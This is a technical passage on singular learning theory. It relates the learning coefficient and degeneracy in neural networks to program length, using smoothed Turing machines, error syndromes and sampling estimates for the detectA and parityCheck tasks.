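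A small example shows the second problem. Suppose a model with one weight outputs cos w on one input and sin w on another, and both correct answers are zero. The average squared error is ½ for every w, so λ = 0, even though the outputs change with w.

Bushnaq and colleagues therefore replace the correct answers with the network's own outputs. If w* is the trained setting, their behavioural loss is the average over the training inputs of

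|f(x, w) − f(x, w*)|²

where f(x, w) is the network's output. This loss is zero at w*, so w* is always a minimum, and it stays at zero only where the network gives the same output on every training input. In the example, it equals 1 − cos(w − w*), which is roughly (w − w*)²/2 near w*, so λ is ½ instead of 0.

They combine this with the finite tolerance ε from earlier. The coefficient at tolerance ε is the slope of log V(ε) against log ε at that point, and they call twice this slope the effective parameter count. How to choose ε is an open question. One of their suggestions is to train several networks from different random starts and use the variation between them.

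Bushnaq and colleagues conjecture that a description of the network with all redundancy removed would need exactly as many parameters as the network's effective parameter count. If so, degeneracy would measure how many real numbers a description needs, though perhaps not how many bits. The zero map seems to be a problem for this conjecture. Its effective parameter count in the 10-10-10 network is 75 at its lowest, while a description free of redundancy would need either no numbers or, if the matrix is written out, 100.

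### Three sources of degeneracy

Bushnaq and colleagues identify three features of a network that free some of its weights. They don't claim that the list is complete.

Linear dependence between activations is one source of degeneracy. Suppose a layer of 100 units feeds a layer of 50, and the 100 activations span only 60 dimensions over the training data. The next layer's weights affect the output only through those 60 dimensions. Each of the 40 missing dimensions frees one weight direction for each of the 50 receiving units, which makes 2,000 free directions and lowers λ by 1,000. In practice no dimension is exactly empty. But if the activations along a dimension are typically smaller than √ε, an order-one change to the weights that act on it changes the loss by less than about ε, so the dimension counts as missing at that tolerance.

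The free weights could still affect the output on inputs outside the training data, just like the weights of an idle unit. Bushnaq and colleagues observe that weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, pushes these weights towards zero. The network then ignores the unused dimension on new inputs too. Weight decay is therefore a good reason to expect trained networks to compute simpler functions than λ alone would guarantee.

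Degeneracy can also arise on the output side, through linear dependence between the gradients that measure how the final output responds to the total input of each unit in the next layer. If the output doesn't respond to some combination of those inputs, the weights that feed the combination, one for each unit in the earlier layer, are free to first approximation. The approximation can fail because the loss may have no curvature in either of two directions and still rise when the weights move along both together. This happens for the tanh unit with all its weights at zero, where D behaves like |a|²|b|².

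The last source is ReLU units that fire on exactly the same training inputs, which Bushnaq and colleagues call synchronised. If units 1 and 2 always switch on and off together, then for any positive t,

ReLU(z₁ + t·z₂) = ReLU(z₁) + t·ReLU(z₂)

where z₁ and z₂ are their inputs. One can therefore mix some of unit 2's incoming weights into unit 1 and correct for it in unit 2's outgoing weights, without changing any output. A block of k synchronised units whose inputs are linearly independent has k² free directions of this kind, including the ordinary rescaling of each unit. In a layer of 100 units, rescaling alone gives 100 free directions, 50 synchronised pairs give 200, and a single block of 100 gives 10,000. In that extreme case the layer has stopped acting as a nonlinearity, and its incoming and outgoing matrices merge into one. Attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information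 between positions in a text, behave similarly. If two heads always attend to the same positions and each works with 64 numbers, they have up to 8,192 extra free directions.

The most degenerate solution for the zero map in the 10-10-10 network has all three. The hidden activations span only five dimensions, which frees 50 weights in B. The output responds to only five hidden dimensions, which frees 50 in A. Linear units are always synchronised, so there are 25 more directions in which changes to A and B cancel each other. In total, 125 of the 200 directions are free, which leaves the 75 constraints counted above.

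These features have some connection to short programs, because dependent activations mean that the network keeps track of fewer variables, and synchronised units mean that it performs fewer distinct operations. Bushnaq and colleagues prove that when the dependence or synchronisation is exact, one can rewrite the network so that each resulting drop in the effective parameter count corresponds to at least one pair of variables in neighbouring layers that don't interact. A program that describes the rewritten network can leave out those pairs, but it still has to describe the remaining interactions, and the theorem doesn't limit how complicated those are.

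### Redundancy in trained networks

Matveev, Esser and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Degeneracy in Neural Networks*, used the behavioural loss to ask whether the task or the size of the network determines how many directions in weight space matter. They trained student networks with 3 to 20 hidden units to imitate a teacher, a ReLU network with 10 inputs, 10 hidden units and 10 outputs. For each trained student, they ranked the directions by the curvature of the behavioural loss. They then set all the weights to zero and restored the trained values one direction at a time, until the student performed well again.

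Each extra hidden unit gives a student 21 more weights and biases. Each extra unit added about 10.8 directions to the number needed while the students were narrower than the teacher, but only 1.7 once they were wider. This fits the view that the function mostly determines the number of relevant directions and that extra weights mostly add freedom. The levelling off did not appear when Matveev and colleagues required a very close match.

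Matveev and colleagues also tried deleting individual weights or whole units. The number of weights they had to keep continued to rise after the students became wider than the teacher, so the redundancy was not simply due to idle units. The free directions seem to be combinations of weights spread over many units, as one would expect from dependent activations.

In networks trained to recognise handwritten digits, by contrast, the number of directions required rose roughly in proportion to the number of weights as the hidden layers widened from 32 to 160 units, although accuracy stayed between 95% and 97%. These results are weak evidence because they come from one training run per width and from accuracy targets of at most 92%, about what a linear classifier achieves. Still, they don't suggest that the task alone determines the number of directions.

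The number of directions also differs from 2λ. A weight that must stay at zero adds ½ to λ, but in the teacher-student experiment the reconstruction starts from zero, so it gets such a weight right without using a direction. When Matveev and colleagues ranked directions by their estimated contribution to the trained network, which puts these cases last, the count roughly halved. In this respect the count is closer than λ to a program's length. But each direction is a list of numbers as long as the network's own list of weights. A student that needs only a few directions therefore has a short description only if the directions themselves do, and Matveev and colleagues leave open whether they do.

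### Why modular networks might be more degenerate

Bushnaq and colleagues give a heuristic argument that modular networks tend to have a lower λ. They begin with two modules that have their own inputs and outputs and no connections between them. The behavioural loss is then a function of the first module's weights plus a function of the second's, so a free direction in one module stays free however the other module's weights change. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi list the general rule that when non-negative losses depend on separate weights, their values of λ add.

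In a connected network, moving along one free direction can stop another from being free. At the centre of the cross in w₁²w₂², either weight can change alone without changing the function's value, but both can't change together, and the two weights count as only one free direction.

If the first module sends a few signals to the second, a change that is harmless inside the first may alter one of these signals and interfere with the second. To rule this out, we can count only the changes that leave every signal the same. Each signal then adds a constraint, so fewer signals should mean more free directions.

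Weak connections should cost less than strong ones. If a connection has weight w between √ε and 1, Bushnaq and colleagues estimate its cost as

1 − 2 · log w / log ε

times the cost of a connection with weight 1. At ε = 10⁻⁴, a connection of weight 0.1 costs half as much as one of weight 1, and a connection of weight 0.01 costs nothing. By this measure, two connections of weight 0.1 are as bad as a single connection of weight 1.

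The argument needs several assumptions:

- The weights that connect the modules stay fixed while the others vary.
- Each signal removes about the same number of free directions, independently of the other signals.
- The modules have as much internal freedom as the parts of a comparable non-modular network.
- Modular solutions with low loss exist, and non-modular solutions don't have some other source of degeneracy that outweighs the effect.

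Bushnaq and colleagues say that they haven't worked out what happens when the connecting weights vary, and that they can't confidently conclude that more modular networks have lower counts overall.

In a linear network, λ can be much lower when the connections between modules are held fixed than when they can vary. Suppose we split the 10-10-10 network into two 5-5-5 modules, each computing a rank-1 map. With the connections between them held at zero, each module has λ = 10.5, for a total of 21. The full network also contains 100 connecting weights, and when these can vary too, λ is 42. Every rank-2 map in this network has this same λ, including maps that mix all the inputs and outputs, so modularity makes no difference to λ here.

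A linear network can undo any mixing by a change of coordinates, but ReLU units mostly can't, so this doesn't refute the argument for ordinary networks. It does mean that adding up the freedom inside the modules isn't enough to show that modularity creates degeneracy. Weights that have to stay at zero to keep two modules apart are constrained too, and the freedom gained from modularity has to outweigh those constraints.

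### Does modularity shorten a program?

Modular structure can reduce K(f), the length of the shortest program that computes a function f, if the function itself splits into independent parts. Suppose f has 20 input bits and two output bits. If each output depends on its own ten inputs, two tables of 1,024 bits are enough to specify f. If both outputs depend on all 20 inputs, the tables have 2,097,152 bits in total, and for most such functions no program is much shorter. Dividing a given program into subroutines doesn't reduce K(f), because K(f) depends on the function and not on how a particular program is organized.

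Independence can shorten the program without lowering λ. A linear map made of two separate 5 × 5 blocks with arbitrary entries needs 50 numbers instead of 100, so its program is about half as long as that of an arbitrary 10 × 10 map. If both maps have full rank, λ is 50 for both. Repetition causes a similar mismatch, as it did for the hexagon. A program can store a repeated operation once, but a fully connected network has to learn each copy separately, and the weights of every copy count towards λ. Only an architecture that applies the same weights in several places, as a transformer does at each position in a text, avoids this repeated counting.

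The argument depends on comparing λ in modular and non-modular networks with equal loss, but no published experiment seems to do this. Two recent papers are relevant to the argument's assumptions. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) compares modular and non-modular designs in a toy model with 1,000 tasks. The modular design gives each task its own parameter. Its loss is higher early in training and lower later on, provided the number of parameters isn't too large. So low-loss modular solutions can exist, at least where someone has built the modules in. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) finds that modules emerge when training includes a particular penalty. The penalty changes what training minimises, so these modules aren't evidence that training on its own favours degenerate solutions.

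Other researchers look for parts of a network that matter only on some inputs. *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (2025) starts from the hypothesis that a network has more free directions on a subset of its data than on all of it. The method in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) divides a network's weights into simple components and tries to use as few of them as possible on each input. For example, a component that handles only French text could change without affecting the network's output on English text. λ over the whole dataset misses this kind of structure, because a weight is constrained if it matters on any reasonable share of the inputs, even a small one. Program length is similar, since a subroutine takes up the same space whether the program calls it constantly or once in a thousand runs.

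## How can a Turing machine be turned into a singularity?

For most trained networks, nobody knows the shortest program that computes the same function, so one can't check directly whether a low λ goes with a short program. A Turing machine is easier to check because its program is a finite table that anyone can read. But these programs are discrete. Changing one instruction gives a different program with nothing in between, so there is no volume to measure and hence no λ. *Geometry of Program Synthesis* (Clift, Murfet and Wallbridge, 2021) makes the space of programs continuous, using a method from *Derivatives of Turing machines in Linear Logic* (Clift and Murfet, 2018). Each setting of the model's weights is a program whose instructions may be uncertain, and the ordinary programs are the corners of the weight space. A correct program is then a point where D is zero. If D also has zero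 slope there, the point is a singularity of D.

### The table as a code

A Turing machine has a tape divided into squares, a head over one of them, and a current state. At each step, the machine uses the symbol under the head and the current state to look up an entry in a table. The entry gives the symbol to write, the next state, and whether the head moves left, moves right or stays in place. With N symbols and M states, the table has NM entries.

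Clift and colleagues use a small task called detectA, in which the machine has to accept a string of A's and B's if it contains an A and reject it otherwise. Murfet and Troiani give a natural machine for it, which starts in the reject state with its head on the first letter. It always writes back the symbol that it has just read. The rest of each of its six entries is:

| Symbol read | If the machine is in reject | If the machine is in accept |
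|---|---|---|
| blank | remain in reject, don't move | remain in accept, don't move |
| A | switch to accept, don't move | remain in accept, don't move |
| B | remain in reject, move right | remain in accept, don't move |

On the string BA, the machine reads the B, stays in reject and moves right. It then reads the A and enters accept, which it never leaves.

Each entry has 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 possible values, so there are 18⁶, or about 34 million, tables of this size. Finding a correct table from examples means searching through this finite list.

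### Noisy codes

To make this list continuous, Clift and colleagues replace each instruction with probability distributions over the next state, the symbol to write and the move. In a noisy code, the entry for (A, reject) might lead to accept with probability 0.9 and back to reject with probability 0.1. An ordinary table is the special case where each distribution puts all its probability on one option.

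The probabilities in a distribution add up to 1, so a distribution over N symbols has N − 1 free numbers. The new state adds M − 1 and the three possible moves add 2, which makes N + M for each entry. The space of noisy codes therefore has dimension

d = NM(N + M)

For detectA this is 6 × 5 = 30. These 30 numbers play the part of a network's weights.

A universal machine runs the code. It has one tape for the code, one for the simulated machine's current state, one for the simulated machine's own tape, and a staging tape. To simulate one step, it scans the whole code and compares the first two symbols of each entry with the current symbol and state. When both match, it copies the entry's three instructions to the staging tape and carries them out only after reaching the end of the code. If it carried them out immediately, an uncertain state could match several entries in the same scan, and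 it could become unclear which step the simulated machine was on. One simulated step takes 10NM + 5 steps of the universal machine, or 65 for detectA.

This machine isn't strictly universal, because it can only run tables with the given N symbols and M states. Murfet and Troiani point out that any finite collection of Turing machines will fit if N and M are large enough.

Each time the universal machine needs an instruction, it draws a new sample from the corresponding distribution. Suppose the (A, reject) entry leads to accept with probability 0.9, and every other instruction is the same as in the table above. On the string A, the machine accepts with probability 0.9 after one step. If it is still in reject, it samples the same entry again, so the probability rises to 0.99 after two steps and 0.999 after three. If it drew one sample and kept it for the whole run, the probability would stay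 at 0.9.

The smooth machine also treats the symbol and the state as independent, even when they are correlated. Suppose the machine is equally likely to be in reject over an A or in accept over a B. Under ordinary probability it would never use the entry for (A, accept), but the smooth machine uses it a quarter of the time. Clift and colleagues compare this to the beliefs of a "naive" Bayesian observer. An ordinary observer would have to keep track of joint distributions, which are much harder to compute.

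Running the simulated machine for a fixed number of steps t gives a distribution over its final state. The samples drawn during a run determine the final state, and their probability is a product of numbers from the code. The probability of a given final state is the sum of these products over all the sequences of samples that lead to it. This sum is a polynomial in the weights, so the model is smooth.

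### From outputs to D(w)

The inputs x come from a finite set with probabilities q(x), and each has one correct answer. The divergence is then

D(w) = − Σ q(x) · log p(correct answer | x, w)

It is zero when the code gives the right answer with certainty on every input that can occur. All correct machines meet this condition, and so do many noisy codes. For example, the detectA machine above never reads its entries for (blank, accept) and (B, accept), so those two entries can have any distributions. Clift and colleagues call the picture of solutions as isolated points "a false intuition based on regular models".

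In a task with definite answers, all solutions lie on the boundary of the space of noisy codes, because any run that ends in a wrong answer must have probability exactly zero. At least one sample in that run must therefore have probability zero.

### The shift machine

The geometry of even a small universal machine is hard to work out by hand, so Clift and colleagues use a simpler example, the shift machine. Its input is a counter followed by three letters. It shifts the letters left by the counter's value and fills the gap with A's, so 2BAB becomes 0BAA.

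Only two squares are uncertain. The counter is 2 with probability h and otherwise 0, and the first letter is A with probability k and otherwise B. The point (h, k) in the unit square serves as the code. The other two letters, a₂ and a₃, are the input, and the first letter of the final string is the output.

The output depends on two independent samples of the counter, so it is the original first letter with probability (1 − h)², a₂ with probability 2h(1 − h), and a₃ with probability h². The output can be a₂, as if the letters had moved one place, even though the counter is never 1.

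Suppose the right answer is always a₃ and all four combinations of a₂ and a₃ are equally likely. Then h must be 1 in any solution. The value of k doesn't matter, because the machine shifts the first letter off the end. So the solutions form one edge of the square, and the ends of that edge, k = 0 and k = 1, are the two solutions that are ordinary programs.

Near this edge, let u = 1 − h. If a₂ and a₃ differ, the machine gives the wrong answer with probability about 2u. If they match, this probability is at most u². Averaging over the four inputs gives D ≈ u. (The formula in the paper leaves out the 2h(1 − h) term when the two letters match. This omission doubles the slope but doesn't change the solutions or λ.) The codes with D below ε form a strip of width about ε, so λ = 1.

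Pinning one direction would give λ = 1/2 if D rose quadratically, but here D rises in proportion to u. Because D can't be negative, its slope must be zero at any solution in the interior of the space. At a solution on the boundary the slope can be nonzero, as it is in this example. With this D, the programs on the boundary are therefore not singular points, although Clift and colleagues say that every solution is one.

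Murfet and Troiani fix this using a method they credit to Thomas Waring's 2021 master's thesis. They mix a small fraction μ of a fair coin toss into both the true answers and the model's predictions. If the code errs with probability e, the new divergence is roughly e²/μ as long as e is much smaller than μ. In the shift machine, D is now proportional to u², so each program is a singularity and λ = 1/2. More generally, D is within constant factors of the average of e² over the inputs. This average is a polynomial and has the same λ as D.

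The smoothing makes no practical difference until ε is well below μ. With μ equal to one in a million, a Bayesian learner would need many millions of examples to tell that λ is 1/2 and not 1.

Clift and colleagues also consider a task with random answers. The input is always AB and the right output is A half of the time. Such tasks come up when someone tries to fit a program to the observed behaviour of a partly trained agent. The machine outputs A with probability (1 − h)²k + 2h(1 − h), which is 1/2 when

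k = (1 − 2h)² / (2(1 − h)²)

This is a curve that starts at (0, ½), touches the bottom of the square at h = ½ and leaves through the top at h ≈ 0.71. Here D rises quadratically without any smoothing, so λ = 1/2. The curve doesn't pass through any corner, so no ordinary program solves this task. A degenerate solution in this model can therefore be a mixture that doesn't correspond to any one program.

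### A bound from unread code

Clift and colleagues use the entries that a machine never reads to relate λ to program length. Suppose a correct machine uses only M′ of the M available states and N′ of the N symbols, where N′ includes all the symbols that occur in the input. Let c(q) be the smallest product M′N′ among all correct machines. Their Theorem 4.1 is

λ ≤ ½(M + N) · c(q)

where λ is the lowest coefficient of any solution to the task.

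To prove it, we take a correct machine with the smallest product, fix its M′N′ used entries, and let all the others vary. Each resulting code is a solution because the machine never reaches the entries that vary. Each used entry has M + N coordinates, so the family has M′N′(M + N) fixed coordinates.

Suppose every distribution in the used entries puts a small probability, at most s, on wrong values. The result of t simulated steps depends on a limited number R of samples, so the probability that at least one of them is wrong is at most Rs, and so is the probability of a wrong answer. With the smoothed D, the divergence is therefore at most a constant times s². The counting argument for networks then applies, so λ is at most half the number of fixed coordinates, which is ½M′N′(M + N).

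Clift and colleagues count the fixed coordinates in the same way, then cite a theorem of Watanabe for the last step. The factor ½ depends on the smoothing. With the original D, the divergence is bounded only by a constant times s, and the same argument gives λ ≤ (M + N)c(q), a bound twice as large.

The argument applies to every correct machine, not just the one with the smallest product. If a machine uses M′ states and N′ symbols, then λ at its code is at most ½(M + N)M′N′. So in this model, a version of the claim that short programs have low coefficients holds for each short program. This doesn't imply that all solutions for a simple function are degenerate, since a roundabout program for the same function may use many more entries.

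Code that the machine never reads plays the same role here as a ReLU unit that never fires. Murfet and Troiani expect many other ways of smoothing a universal machine to give a similar relation, because unused bits will often create degeneracy whatever the noise model.

### What c(q) measures

c(q) is only a stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity. It is measured in table entries rather than bits, although each entry takes log₂(3MN) bits to write when M and N are fixed. Unlike K(f), it also depends only on inputs that can occur and on what the machine does within t steps.

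To justify the comparison, Clift and colleagues consider a machine that starts on a blank tape and must print a given string s. If t is large enough, c(q) for this task equals the Kolmogorov complexity of s up to a constant factor that depends only on the universal machine. But a fixed M and N allow only finitely many programs, so longer strings eventually need a larger table, which means a different universal machine and a different constant.

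λ and c(q) also depend on how the universal machine is built. Clift and colleagues suggest adding states that trigger built-in subroutines, which would be like writing the code in a higher-level programming language. A task that needs many entries on the original machine might then need only a few. Such a change can raise or lower Kolmogorov complexity by only a bounded number of bits. Murfet and Troiani say that no present theory offers a similar guarantee for the geometry of D, and that they aren't sure what one would look like.

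The theorem gives only an upper bound on λ, so it doesn't rule out a low λ when every correct program is long. This affects two of Clift and colleagues' conclusions. They argue that with little data, the posterior may put more weight on a short program that makes some mistakes than on a longer, more accurate one. This may well happen, but it requires the longer program to have a higher λ, which an upper bound can't show. They also say that sampling from the posterior will probably find a solution of low complexity, if it finds one at all. That is reasonable if "complexity" means λ, but concluding that the program is short would require the converse of the theorem.

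### When the bound says something

If D is smooth, λ is at most d/2 at any solution, where d/2 = ½NM(N + M). The theorem's bound is this general limit multiplied by c(q)/NM, the fraction of the table that the shortest program uses. If that program uses every state and symbol, the two bounds are equal.

This is the case for detectA in its own space. The machine above uses three symbols and two states, so its product is 6 and the bound is ½ × 5 × 6 = 15, the value for a regular model with 30 weights. The bound becomes useful only when there are more states than the program needs:

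| States available | Dimension d | d/2 | Bound for the six-entry program | Bits needed to write six entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 15 | 15 | 25 |
| 10 | 390 | 195 | 39 | 39 |
| 100 | 30,900 | 15,450 | 309 | 59 |

With ten states, the bound is a fifth of d/2. (It equals the number of bits in this row only by coincidence.) With 100 states, it is only 2% of d/2, so the solution is highly degenerate within its own space. But the bound rises from 15 to 309, although the program does the same thing and the number of bits only slightly more than doubles. Each additional state adds another wrong option to every used entry, and the proof treats the probability of each wrong option as one more number that has to stay near zero. So even an exact value of λ would be hard to convert into a program length without knowing the size of the table.

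The bound is also loose, because M′N′ includes entries that the program never reads and because a program may ignore parts of the entries it does read. The detectA machine reads only four of its six entries. If we let the other two vary, 20 coordinates remain fixed and λ is at most 10 instead of 15. By sampling, Clift and colleagues found a different solution in which 14 of the 30 coordinates can vary, so λ ≤ ½(30 − 14) = 8.

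We can do better by finding everything that a correct machine could do differently without changing its answer. Suppose a machine moves right whenever it is in reject and reads a B or a blank. While in reject, it never returns to a square it has left, so it can write anything there. When it reads an A it enters accept, and from that step on it can write anything and move anywhere as long as it stays in accept. The symbols written in all six entries are therefore free, and so are the moves in four of them, which makes 12 + 8 = 20 free coordinates. The other ten are fixed, so λ is at most 5 with the smoothed D, or 10 with the original one.

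All these counts are for the same task and the same number of table entries. Clift and colleagues acknowledge this limitation when they call λ the more refined measure, since it depends on how a program uses each symbol and state as well as how many it uses. Murfet and Troiani later worked out this dependence from the pattern of reading errors that change the answer.

### Estimates from sampling

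Clift and colleagues also tried to estimate λ by experiment for detectA and for a harder task, parityCheck. Despite its name, parityCheck is the task of deciding whether a string has as many A's as B's. Their machine for it has four symbols and six states. It overwrites one A and one B with X, returns to the start of the string after each pair, and accepts if no letter is left unpaired. The space of noisy codes has 24 × 10 = 240 dimensions. The machine uses the whole table, so the bound is 120, which is again d/2.

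For both tasks, they used a uniform prior and drew noisy codes from the posterior with the No-U-Turn sampler, a standard method that uses the slope of the loss to propose its next sample. They sampled at five values of β, which multiplies the loss, and plotted the average total loss against 1/β, which can be thought of as a temperature. In theory, the points lie close to a straight line with slope λ. To save computing time, they calculated each simulated step directly instead of running the universal machine.

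| | detectA | parityCheck |
|---|---|---|
| Examples in each dataset | 200 | 100 |
| String lengths | 4 up to 7, 8, 9 or 10 | 1 up to 5, 6 or 7 |
| Simulated steps t | 10 | 42 |
| Samples in each run | 20,000 | 2,000 |
| Datasets | 4 | 3 |
| Central temperature | log 500 or log 1000 | log 300 |

The estimates, with standard deviations in brackets, were:

| Task | Longest string | Estimate at the lower temperature | Estimate at the higher temperature |
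|---|---|---|---|
| detectA | 7 | 8.1 (3.5) | 6.5 (2.1) |
| detectA | 8 | 4.6 (1.2) | 4.4 (1.1) |
| detectA | 9 | 5.3 (2.4) | 4.0 (1.9) |
| detectA | 10 | 3.2 (1.2) | 3.4 (1.0) |
| parityCheck | 5 | 4.4 (0.3) | – |
| parityCheck | 6 | 4.0 (0.4) | – |
| parityCheck | 7 | 3.9 (0.3) | – |

All of these estimates are far below half the dimension, which is 15 for detectA and 120 for parityCheck. The experiments are consistent with the general claim that programs correspond to highly degenerate solutions. They don't show that longer programs have higher coefficients, because the parityCheck program has four times as many entries as the detectA program, but its estimates fall within the range of detectA's.

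Clift and colleagues describe the results as "rough estimates consistent with the theory" and say that accurate ones would require much longer runs of the sampler. The two tasks are also hard to compare because they differ in the number of examples, the number of samples and the temperature. The sampler explores the whole space of noisy codes, so the estimates concern the most degenerate solutions to each task, which may not be near the programs that Clift and colleagues had in mind.

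Another problem is that both tasks are easy to guess. When strings have between 4 and 10 random letters, fewer than 2% of them have no A, so a dataset of 200 should contain only three or four strings to reject. A noisy code could ignore its input and accept with probability 98%. Only its new-state distributions have to be right, so the other 24 coordinates are free. On average, its total loss over the dataset is only about 18 higher than that of a perfect program. At a temperature of log 500, this makes it about 18 times less probable, but the greater volume of similar codes could easily make up for the difference. If the longest string has seven letters instead of ten, the factor is about 70. This may be why the detectA estimates tend to fall as the strings get longer.

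For parityCheck, rejecting everything gives the right answer on more than 80% of the strings, partly because a string of odd length can never have equal numbers of A's and B's. A noisy guess is less competitive there, since it is about 3,000 times less probable than a perfect program. But the space is much larger, and the sampler took only a tenth as many samples. Clift and colleagues warn that a learner can get stuck in regions where the code is wrong but very degenerate, which they call siren minima. The slope of the line could then reflect λ for a region of bad guesses instead of λ for correct programs, and the published tables list the slopes without the average losses that would tell the two apart. Fixing this would require both longer runs of the sampler and datasets with many more strings on which a guess is likely to fail.

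## Which features of a program set its learning coefficient?

A program that leaves most of its table unread has a low learning coefficient, but other features matter too. The correct machines for detectA in the last section all filled a table of six entries, but they left different numbers of coordinates free. Murfet and Troiani explain such differences by looking at what happens when the universal machine misreads the code. The pattern of misreadings that change the program's answer determines the shape of D near the program.

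### Misreadings and error syndromes

Near an ordinary program, each coordinate of a noisy code is the probability that the universal machine misreads a particular instruction as a particular wrong value. For example, it might read "reject" as the next state where the entry for (A, reject) gives "accept". The natural detectA machine has 30 such probabilities, all of which are zero at the program itself.

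The universal machine draws a fresh sample every time it reads an instruction, so it can make the same misreading many times in a single run. An error syndrome records, for each sample in the run, either "no error" or the wrong value that came up. An input and an error syndrome together determine the whole run, including the answer.

Suppose the detectA machine runs for two simulated steps. The instruction for (A, reject) can then affect the result through eight separate samples. Six arise when the universal machine looks for the right entry for the second step, because it compares the current state with the state in each of the six entries, and the noise model draws the current state afresh for each comparison. The seventh supplies the next state if the machine uses the instruction in its second step. The eighth matters only if no entry matches, because the machine then keeps the state it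 had.

Eight error syndromes therefore contain this misreading once and no other misreading. Murfet and Troiani check each one on the inputs A, B, AB, BA, AA and BB. Only one of the eight is harmful, and only on BA, where the machine moves past the B, reads the A in its second and last step, and fails to accept. On the input A, a bad sample can spoil one comparison, but the machine still ends in accept.

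The influence function gᵢ(x) is the number of error syndromes that contain exactly one misreading, of kind i, and give the wrong answer on input x. In this example, it is 1 for the input BA and 0 for the other five.

### When does each instruction matter independently?

Write wᵢ for the probability of misreading i, and e(x,w) for the probability of a wrong answer on x. When all the wᵢ are small, two misreadings in the same run are much rarer than one, so

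e(x,w) ≈ Σᵢ gᵢ(x) wᵢ

With the smoothing from the last section, D is roughly 1/μ times the average of e² over the inputs. Murfet and Troiani call this average H. Squaring the sum gives

H(w) ≈ Σᵢ Σⱼ E[gᵢ(x)gⱼ(x)] wᵢwⱼ

where E is the average over inputs. The Hessian, which is the matrix of second derivatives of H, therefore has the entries 2E[gᵢ(x)gⱼ(x)]. An entry is large if misreadings i and j often spoil the same inputs, and it is zero if no input is sensitive to both.

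H curves upward in every direction only if the influence functions are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. In a nondegenerate code, then, every possible misreading has an independent effect on the answers. The condition fails if an instruction never affects the answers, or if misreadings of two instructions always change the answers to the same inputs in the same proportions.

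Murfet and Troiani claim that typical codes are highly degenerate. One reason is the number of inputs in the test, which has little to do with the program. With k inputs, each influence function is a list of k numbers, and at most k such lists can be independent. The rank of the Hessian (the number of independent curved directions) is therefore at most k. For example, a code with 30 coordinates can only be nondegenerate if the test has at least 30 inputs.

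### From harmful patterns to λ

The Hessian alone doesn't determine λ when some directions are flat to second order. Murfet and Troiani therefore express every Taylor coefficient of H in terms of counts of error syndromes, including syndromes with several misreadings. They then use the Newton polyhedron, a shape determined by which terms appear in the Taylor series.

To build it, plot each term of H as a point whose coordinates are its exponents, so that w₁²w₂⁴ becomes (2, 4). Take the smallest convex region that contains all these points, and add every point that can be reached from it by increasing coordinates. The diagonal line (s, s, …, s) starts outside this region and enters it at some value of s, which we call l. The bound is

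λ ≤ 1/l

The bound equals the true λ for three examples from the first section. For w⁴, the diagonal enters at 4, so the bound is 1/4. For w₁² + w₂², the segment between (2, 0) and (0, 2) crosses the diagonal at (1, 1), so the bound is 1. For w₁²w₂², the point is (2, 2), so the bound is 1/2. The bound is too high for (w₁ − w₂)², where l = 1 but λ is 1/2, because it does not account for the cancellation along the line w₁ = w₂.

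This kind of cancellation can't happen at an ordinary program, because the wᵢ are probabilities, which can't be negative, and e(x,w) adds up the probabilities of all the harmful syndromes. The bound should therefore be exact for ordinary programs, although Murfet and Troiani prove only the inequality.

For H to stay below ε, each harmful syndrome must have a probability below about √ε. If we write wᵢ = ε^(uᵢ), the probability of a syndrome is roughly ε raised to the sum of the uᵢ for its misreadings, so that sum must be at least 1/2 for every harmful syndrome. The volume of codes with these values is roughly ε raised to the sum of all the uᵢ. The largest such volume dominates, so λ is the smallest total of the uᵢ that meets this condition.

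| What it takes to get a wrong answer | Smallest total |
|---|---|
| One misreading of one instruction | 1/2 |
| Misreadings of two different instructions in the same run | 1/2 for the pair |
| Two misreadings of the same instruction in one run | 1/4 |
| Misreadings of any two out of three instructions | 3/4 for the three |
| No misreading of the instruction ever matters | 0 |

An instruction's contribution to λ therefore depends on how easily misreading it can make the answer wrong. An instruction that is never read contributes nothing, and one that is read constantly may also contribute little if the program can recover from mistakes. Both instructions still count in full toward the program's length.

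### Two steps of detectA

Murfet and Troiani calculate the Hessian for the natural detectA machine, running for two steps on the six inputs above, which they treat as equally likely. Of the 30 kinds of misreading, 24 have no first-order effect, because a single one never changes the answer. In the remaining six, the numbers in brackets are the values of the influence function:

| Entry | Misreading | Probability | Inputs it can spoil |
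|---|---|---|---|
| (blank, reject) | Next state is accept, not reject | w₁ | B (1) |
| (A, reject) | Next state is reject, not accept | w₂ | BA (1) |
| (A, accept) | Next state is reject, not accept | w₃ | A, AB, AA (1 each) |
| (B, reject) | Next state is accept, not reject | w₄ | B (1), BA (1), BB (2) |
| (B, reject) | Don't move, instead of moving right | w₅ | BA (2) |
| (B, reject) | Move left, instead of moving right | w₆ | BA (1) |

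To second order, each input contributes the square of its probability of a wrong answer:

6H ≈ 3w₃² + (w₁ + w₄)² + (w₂ + w₄ + 2w₅ + w₆)² + (2w₄)²

The first term comes from A, AB and AA, and the other three come from B, BA and BB, in that order. The four squares are independent, so the Hessian has rank 4. Besides the 24 flat coordinates, there are two flat combinations. One raises w₅ and lowers w₂ by twice as much, and the other raises w₆ and lowers w₂ by the same amount. Both leave the third square unchanged.

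Any correct program would have at least 24 flat directions out of 30 on this test, because there are only six inputs. That makes the small number of curved directions, four, less remarkable than Murfet and Troiani suggest. The rank drops from six to four because the machine treats A, AB and AA alike, and that drop does reflect how the program works.

The rank also understates how tightly the task constrains the code. Murfet and Troiani point out that the two flat combinations lead out of the space of noisy codes, because w₂ is already zero at the program and a probability can't be negative. Within the space, H can only be small if all six probabilities are small, so each adds 1/2 to λ. The total is 3, whereas half the rank would be 2.

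The other 24 kinds of misreading also contribute, because some of them are harmful in combination. On the input A, the machine might write B by mistake in the first step and then misread the next state for (B, accept) as reject. Neither error alone causes a wrong answer, but together they can. This pair adds at least 1/2 to λ, so λ is at least 3.5.

We can find an upper bound on λ by looking for a set of instructions that guarantees the correct answer. If the next state is correct in all six entries and the machine moves right when it reads B in reject, nothing else in the program affects the answer during these two steps. This fixes eight of the 30 probabilities at zero, six for wrong next states and two for wrong moves, so λ is at most 8/2 = 4.

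These numbers can't be compared with the sampling estimates from the last section, because Clift and colleagues ran detectA for ten steps on strings of at least four letters and didn't smooth D.

### Error correction

In 1956, John von Neumann showed how to build reliable computers from unreliable parts by repeating each step several times and taking a majority vote. If a program can recover from misreadings in a similar way, H should be very flat around it.

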